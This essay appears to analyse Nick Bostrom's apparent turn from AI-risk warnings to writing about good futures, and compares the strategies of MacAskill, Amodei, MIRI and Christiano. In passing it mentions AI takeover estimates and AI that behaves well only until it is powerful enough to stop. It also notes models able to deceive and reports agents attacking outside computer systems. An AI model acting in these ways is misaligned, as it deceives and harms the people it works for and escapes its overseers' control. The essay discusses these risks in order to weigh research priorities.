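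He might also have a personal interest in haste. Bostrom was 53 in 2026, and medicine developed by a superintelligence might save his life. But his formula suggests his age makes little difference. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about seven years for someone with 30 years left to live, compared with 9.4 years for the average person. Bostrom has also wanted people to live much longer since the 1990s, so that wish alone cannot explain why he wrote about existing people in 2026 and about future generations in 2003. It might explain more when combined with his shorter forecasts, since a cure for ageing matters more to someone who thinks he could live to receive it. Nothing he has published shows that this influenced him.

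A LessWrong commenter suggested, more generously, that Bostrom had spent years promoting the impersonal view, was uncertain whether it was right, and wanted to see what a very different view would imply. This fits both Bostrom's remarks about the moral parliament and his habit of moving on from subjects that others have taken up. It does not explain why he published the argument for speed first, when AI companies were already racing one another.

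### How people received the change

The story that Bostrom had recanted spread within days of the UnHerd interview in November 2023. Jordan Chase-Young introduced a long extract on Twitter with the word "FINALLY", and Louis Anslow, another critic of AI pessimism, posted that Bostrom had "broken ranks". On his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen linked to Chase-Young's post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". Cowen was alluding to the investor Peter Thiel, who had called Bostrom the Antichrist more than once and was serious, as far as Mowshowitz could tell.

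The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* announced that one of the biggest prophets of AI doom had "done an about-face". The headline refers to doomers in general, but Bostrom is the only one in the article who admits anything. It presents its other two examples, Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, as still giving warnings. The article also reports that Bostrom thought concern was too low and that a hostile AI was a likelier danger than a ban on AI. Although it presents him as a convert, it argues that he is wrong on this main point, since the danger is "purely theoretical and fictional" while opposition to nuclear power and genetic engineering has done real harm.

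The extract Chase-Young posted came from roughly the last fifth of the interview, after a long discussion of existential risk. UnHerd's title, "How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", was misleading in the other direction, since Bostrom had mentioned tyranny only as one possibility. Mowshowitz thought that, among people who play down the danger, only the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose entire comment was "FFS", had understood what Bostrom said.

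Later interviewers treated the question as open. In July 2024 Robert Wright spent several minutes of his conversation with Bostrom on "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?", according to NonZero Newsletter (2024). Another podcast, Big Technology, chose the title *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine*. With the "maybe", the title is literally true, since Bostrom has always thought that AI might turn out well, but the joke only works if he used to deny it. In September 2025 Al-Sibai again presented him as a man with a "dire warning". Journalists could support either story because he kept talking about both risks and benefits.

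The 2026 paper gave advocates of faster AI something more substantial than a remark in an interview. Bostrom's abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution the same month. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous leader of the effective accelerationism movement, praised him for endorsing its cause and said that the greatest existential risk is slowing down. The philosopher Émile Torres, a longstanding critic, wrote that the paper "encapsulates much of what's abhorrent" about Bostrom's worldview. Both admirers and critics took the paper as a statement of his beliefs.

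They had some excuse. Haggstrom noticed hints of the same attitude in *Deep Utopia* and in an October 2025 interview with Bostrom, and he argued that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave until later. This criticism is fair even if every sentence in the paper is true, because a researcher who publishes only part of an analysis can expect people to act on that part.

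### Whether a change of subject can weaken a warning

People who cannot judge a technical argument often look at how experts behave. If Bostrom starts writing about utopia after raising the alarm about superintelligence, they can reasonably wonder whether he has stopped worrying. His reputation makes this worse. Newspapers pay little attention when optimists say that fear of AI has gone too far, as they often do, but The Daily Beast could treat the same remark as news because it came from Bostrom.

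There is good evidence that advocates of faster AI used his words in this way, but much less evidence that they persuaded anybody. In the Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. If Bostrom's change of subject reassured the public, the effect was too small to show in these surveys. This is unsurprising, since most respondents have probably never heard of him, and by 2024 many other well-known scientists were giving the same warning.

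Any effect would more likely be on people who build or regulate AI, some of whom have read his books. Amodei later called for a slower pace, but there is no record of most of the others doing the same. Mindplex considers Bostrom less influential than he used to be, which would limit both the harm and any good he might do.

A warning can also be more credible when it comes from someone who wants the technology to succeed. Bostrom is hard to dismiss as an enemy of progress, and readers drawn to the benefits in *Deep Utopia* may take his account of the dangers more seriously. Bensinger thought Bostrom was wrong about overreaction but was "extremely glad" that people worried about AI would say such things in public. In his comments in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he argued that a movement that can discuss its possible mistakes can change course if it needs to. If its members kept quiet whenever opponents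 might quote them, they would lose that ability, and outsiders would have less reason to trust the warnings they did give.

An experiment could test which effect is stronger. Researchers could give people Bostrom's 2014 argument, tell half of them that he later turned to the benefits of AI, and ask everyone how worried they are. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

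## How other researchers responded to the same change in debate

Several other people who had worked on AI risk for years also saw the public take up the subject in 2023, and they reached different conclusions about what to work on. William MacAskill of Forethought, like Bostrom, chose to focus on good outcomes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote a long essay on the benefits of AI, then went back to its dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from technical research to public warning. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, called in November 2026 for AI companies to pause part of their research. They all knew that AI risk had become mainstream but responded differently, so that fact alone does not settle what to work on.

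| Who | When | Choice | Where they part from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | August 2025 | Good outcomes | Poor futures are the larger problem, whatever the public thinks |
| Amodei | October 2024, January 2026 | Mostly risk | Markets will supply many of the benefits |
| MIRI | January 2024 | Public warning | Warnings do more good once people are listening |
| Christiano | November 2026 | A pause | Very little time may be left, and a late pause may fail |

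### MacAskill and the size of the problem

In August 2025 MacAskill released Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of five essays and a supplement. He argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as survival itself. His case uses the survival-times-quality model, with p for the chance of survival and q for the quality of a surviving future. In his introduction for Forethought, he compares what people would gain by solving each problem completely. Removing every threat to survival gains (1 − p) × q, and making every surviving future as good as possible gains p × (1 − q). The size of the quality problem relative to the survival problem is therefore:

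p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

| Chance of survival (p) | Quality if people survive (q) | Relative size of the quality problem | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 | MacAskill's main example |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | MacAskill's |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | MacAskill's |
| 50% | 10% | 9 | Illustrative |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | Illustrative |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 | Illustrative |

With MacAskill's main figures, raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. His conclusion that poor quality is the larger problem holds up fairly well if survival is less likely than he thinks. At even odds of survival, poor quality is still nine times as large a problem as the risk to survival, though at a 5% chance the risk to survival is about twice as large. The conclusion depends much more on the low figure for quality, as the last row shows.

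The ratios compare whole problems, but there may be little anyone can do about a huge one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that the case "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are, and he calls the ones he lists only potential actions. The most promising areas in his introduction are preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving AI good values as well as making it correctable, and improving early decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. A reviewer, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, found the central argument surprisingly robust but thought it often relied on too much speculation about how the future will go.

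Some of the proposals have since become more specific. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill discussed the character that companies give their AI systems, which he considers an available but unused way to influence the future. He also discussed making deals with AIs that might be misaligned. AI character is the better answer to the objection about tractability, because companies are training these systems now. Deals with misaligned AIs would mainly help people survive, so they do less to show that work on quality is tractable.

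MacAskill reaches Bostrom's conclusion without relying on his premise about public debate. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he writes that the series was about eight years in the making, so he began it in about 2017, well before ChatGPT. Bostrom started *Deep Utopia* at around the same time. Both men chose to study good outcomes years before the events of 2023, so their agreement is weak evidence that those events made good outcomes a better subject.

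Bostrom and MacAskill also study different parts of the problem. Bostrom describes a world in which everything has already gone well and asks what would be worth having there. MacAskill thinks people know almost nothing about the best futures and that it would be a great mistake to commit to one now. A later Forethought essay develops his idea of *viatopia*, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. The proposal avoids Hanson's complaint that *Deep Utopia* reflects the tastes of Western academics, though open-minded reflection is also a value that some people reject. It also overlaps with work on risk, because lowering existential risk is part of reaching viatopia.

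### Amodei and the argument from leverage

About six months after *Deep Utopia* came out, Amodei (2024) explained in *Machines of Loving Grace* why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. His first reason was that deliberate effort makes more difference to the risks. Powerful market forces drive the technology, so "many (not all)" of its benefits seemed inevitable to him unless the risks derailed everything. A company that expects to earn billions from a cancer drug will develop it whether or not a philosopher writes about the benefits of curing cancer. The risks are not predetermined, he argued, and people can greatly change how likely they are.

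Amodei and Bostrom both choose to work on what other people will leave undone. Bostrom thinks public concern has reduced the need for more warnings, while Amodei thinks commerce has reduced the need for people to promote the benefits. In MacAskill's terms, someone who accepts the leverage argument expects q to be fairly high without special effort. Amodei gives no figure, but if the chance of survival is 80%, q would have to be above 80% for survival to be the larger problem.

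However, Amodei and Bostrom are mostly talking about different benefits. Amodei's essay covers health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Companies can sell cures, and economic growth can reduce poverty. It is much harder to see who would sell a fair settlement between humans and digital minds, or an answer to what people should do with their lives. Most of the questions Bostrom studies could therefore fall under Amodei's qualification "not all".

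Forethought takes the opposite view of markets. MacAskill fears that without a positive vision, people will default to whatever market and geopolitical competition produces, and he sees little reason to expect a result close to the best. A defender of markets could reply that competition will produce good results as long as governments prevent monopolies and tax activities that harm others. Economic theory gives this reply some support, since ideal competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. But an economy can meet that standard while a few people own nearly everything. Markets also respond only to those with money to spend, so a digital mind that owns nothing would have no influence as a customer.

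Commercial demand also produces some safety work. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many of the steps Anthropic takes against catastrophic risks also make its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want. The leverage argument therefore supports work on dangers that customers would not notice or pay to avoid, such as an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. It gives less support to work on making AI follow ordinary instructions.

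Amodei later qualified his own claim about benefits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he worried that regulators would delay medical advances that AI makes possible. Drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he thought a surge of new ones would overwhelm it. If so, people can influence the benefits too, by reforming drug approval. He also wrote that if AI displaces workers, helping people find meaning and purpose is ultimately more important than providing for them economically. But he thought society as a whole would have to work out how to do that, and that policy could mainly give it time. Bostrom would probably agree, and could add that someone has to start working it out.

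Amodei's other reasons for saying little about the benefits concerned how such talk sounds. Praise from an AI company can come across as propaganda, and he disliked leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets. He also thought that people take the subject less seriously when discussions are full of uploaded minds and space travel. Bostrom has no AI company, so the propaganda objection does not apply to him, but the science fiction objection is easy to make against *Deep Utopia*. Amodei still thought an inspiring vision was critical because fear alone would not motivate people enough, which is close to what Bostrom had told Fitch years before.

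### Amodei's return to risk

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* turned back to the dangers of AI in January 2026. He wrote that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible people were the most prominent, and that their quasi-religious language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead. He thought this was unfortunate because the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

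Arguments that depend on how much attention a subject gets are a poor guide to choosing a six-year project, because political attention can change direction more than once in the time it takes to write a book. In November 2023, which Amodei considers the height of concern about AI, Bostrom told UnHerd that there was less need to add to it. Within about two years, politicians were paying more attention to the opportunities, although the polls show that ordinary Americans stayed as worried as before. The mood in government may then have begun to turn again. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November 2026 a White House accord had recommended steps similar to his own proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

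Bostrom fears that concern will overshoot and end in a permanent ban, but if Amodei's account of the backlash is right, the extreme warnings of 2023 and 2024 led governments to do too little. Both men have reason to dislike exaggerated warnings, but the remedy for Amodei's problem is to keep giving sober ones. Haggstrom thought Amodei had made a straw man of other people's warnings, and asked how anyone could discuss Amodei's own "country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like science fiction. Amodei's essay gives little evidence that the wording of the warnings caused the change in debate. Commercial interests and rivalry with China could have produced it anyway.

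In September 2026 Amodei gave a different reason to work on risk now. He thought that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers had nothing suitable to study. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for signs of serious misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believed that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

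If he is right, safety research has become more valuable as it has become more crowded. By McAleese's count, the field grew to 2.75 times its size between 2022 and 2025. Under the logarithmic rule, better models would have to make a newcomer's work 2.75 times as valuable to offset that growth. Nobody has measured whether they have, but that isn't much to require if researchers in 2022 really were studying the equivalent of bacteria. This is a better objection to Bostrom's argument than the claim about markets, because it challenges his assumption that additional work on risk does less good than before.

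### MIRI and the value of a receptive public

MIRI saw the same events of 2023 as a reason to give more warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded it in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent most of the next two decades doing research and building the field. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed".

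In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent extinction, but it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking attendees for their probability of doomsday, and senators took notes. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

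A warning can do more good when people are already listening, because it is more likely to change what governments do. The US Senate, for example, needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty. If 20 of the 100 senators would vote for one that halts AI development, persuading one more has no immediate effect, but if 66 would, persuading one more decides the vote. Each new supporter can matter more than the last until there are enough of them, after which persuading more people has little effect. Bostrom assumes in his remark about the "concern bucket" that society is near or past that point, while MIRI thinks it is still far from it.

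The policy record since then fits MIRI's view better. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI, and no treaty was in force. But this does not show that more warnings would help. If competition between companies and countries is holding governments back, persuading more voters may achieve very little.

MIRI's strategy also depends on the difference between worry and understanding. MIRI (2024) wrote in its May communications strategy that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they "actually get it", meaning they understand why misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Polls suggest that many people are worried without understanding the argument. A writer could therefore accept everything Bostrom said about concern and still find plenty of work in explaining the argument.

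In the same document, MIRI argues that part of a crowded debate was neglected, an argument Bostrom might have made himself. MIRI thought that many organisations already presented a diplomatic version of the danger, as did people who privately agreed with MIRI, but that hardly anyone stated the extreme version in public. It therefore saw "a void at the candid end" of the debate and decided to fill it. The strategy included a short book for general readers, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs, which calls for a global ban.

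If Amodei is right about the backlash, such bluntness might make policymakers less willing to act. MIRI had considered this risk and accepted that some people would dismiss its message in the short term, because it thought a softer one could never justify the measures it wanted. There is no good evidence on which approach works better, and the better approach may differ between voters and government advisers.

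Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She wrote in a footnote to the January update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She thought that technical arguments, ideally supported by experiments, would do more to persuade scientific advisers, regulators and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Her objection was about what MIRI's staff were good at, and the same consideration favours Bostrom's choice, since few people were as well suited to writing *Deep Utopia*.

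A commenter on the update doubted that alignment research was as hopeless as MIRI thought. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 19th century spent decades searching for the ether, the substance thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Adding more people who do similar work might achieve far less than one person with a new idea. If so, a count of 1,100 safety workers greatly overstates how crowded the most valuable part of the field is.

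By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. If extinction is that likely, work on good outcomes has little value because people probably won't survive to benefit from it. Like Bostrom, MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually, so it disagrees with him mainly about how likely people are to survive building it soon, and whether more warnings can change that.

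### Christiano and very short timelines

Christiano is one of the best-known alignment researchers. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers, and later headed safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him on 16 November, but he spoke as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed development. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies went at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

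Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress, the search for better ways to build and train AI, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He thinks a company that built a very powerful AI today and held it back for safety reasons would have a good chance of losing it to spies. China could steal the system, or the methods for building it, and keep developing it. American companies might then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

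This challenges Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI and pause just before full deployment. Such a pause makes the launch safer only if nobody else launches in the meantime, but a thief could launch a stolen system. Christiano proposes making a later pause possible before anyone needs it. His proposal is also less likely to lead to the permanent ban Bostrom fears, because companies could resume once their security was good enough.

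Mowshowitz noted that Christiano might have described much the same situation in 2016, apart from the timing. That difference matters a great deal to anyone choosing what to study. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when they expected AGI, and the median answer was nine years. The table compares a constant yearly chance that fits that median with Christiano's one in three. The comparison is rough because MIRI's poll was about AGI rather than superintelligence, and Christiano gave a figure only for the first year.

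| Time a project needs | Chance it finishes first, 2023 median of nine years | Chance it finishes first, one in three each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93% | 67% |
| 2 years | 86% | 44% |
| 3 years | 79% | 30% |
| 6 years | 63% | 9% |

A book that takes six years, as *Deep Utopia* did, would have had a good chance of appearing in time under the 2023 forecast, but would have very little chance now. In 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought that work on better futures looked comparatively stronger if AGI was at least three years away. Christiano's figure implies at most about a 30% chance of that, because AGI would arrive no later than superintelligence.

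Slow work on risk loses value in the same way. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He wants most of them to press AI companies or the California state government for a pause or an aggressive slowdown in that time. He would have people lobby the federal government if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one earlier in the year, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. A scholar starting a ten-year study of international AI treaties would have as much reason to reconsider as one starting a ten-year study of utopia. Short timelines favour quick work, and more of it is available on risk.

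They do not rule out slower projects altogether. A one in three chance of superintelligence within a year leaves a two in three chance that it takes longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that people need plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He worries that some people are starting to treat the early date as the expected one. A successful pause would also give slow projects more time, so anyone who wants humanity to think carefully about good outcomes has a strong reason to support Christiano's proposal, even if they do not work on it.

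### How much work on good outcomes exists in late 2026

When Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* in 2024, hardly anyone was studying what people should want if AI goes well. MacAskill later told 80,000 Hours that the vision of a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings was "just a void", and that as a moral philosopher he had no clue what it would look like. A few institutions have since taken up the subject.

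Forethought is the clearest example. Besides publishing *Better Futures* and the essays on viatopia, it has helped start a wider conversation, and the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of discussion about the series. But good outcomes are only part of what it studies. In the second week of November 2026, Forethought (2026) published a podcast about whether the United States could dominate space launches and an article about how AI models improve when they use more computing power on a task. The podcast partly counts as work on good outcomes because it bears on who will control resources in space, while the article is about AI progress and its dangers.

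AI companies have also taken up the subject. Google DeepMind now has an institute that publishes essays on the effects of AGI. In September 2026 it published *Principles for a New Utopianism* by Stephen Cave, who directs a centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge. Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and proposes a pragmatic utopianism that learns from the failures of the 20th century. The essay was one of five on the institute's site, and another was about economic policy for AGI. More such work would make the subject less neglected, but Amodei's warning about propaganda applies to it. Independent researchers may still be scarce even if companies publish a lot about the benefits of their own products.

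The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on risk, also has a "Futures" programme. One of the four recent projects it listed on its website in late 2026 belonged to that programme. Including Bostrom's own Macrostrategy Research Initiative, at least four organisations do some visible work on good outcomes. A broader definition of such work would add people who study AI welfare, the values companies give their models, and how to prevent a few people from seizing power. Many of them are already counted as AI safety workers, so they would have to be removed from that count to avoid counting them twice.

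Funding for the subject is harder to measure, because no published total covers it. More may come soon. The blog post *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes MacAskill telling the *Sunday Times* that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the following year. Donors have not said how much of it will go to good outcomes, and most could easily go to safety or global health. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses spending such money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion. If AI could do this research well, money might end the neglect much faster than training new scholars would, and there would be a stronger case for leaving some of the questions until then.

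The subject is therefore less neglected than in 2024, but probably still far more neglected than risk. Even on the generous assumption that 100 people work on good outcomes full time, McAleese's 1,100 safety workers would outnumber them eleven to one. Under the logarithmic rule, a newcomer equally suited to both fields would do more good in the smaller one unless risk matters more than eleven times as much, after allowing for how tractable each problem is. MacAskill's rough estimates suggest that it does not, but he is not confident because he is unsure how tractable work on good outcomes is. MIRI expects extinction by default and thinks work on good outcomes cannot prevent it, so it has good reason to think that risk does matter that much more.
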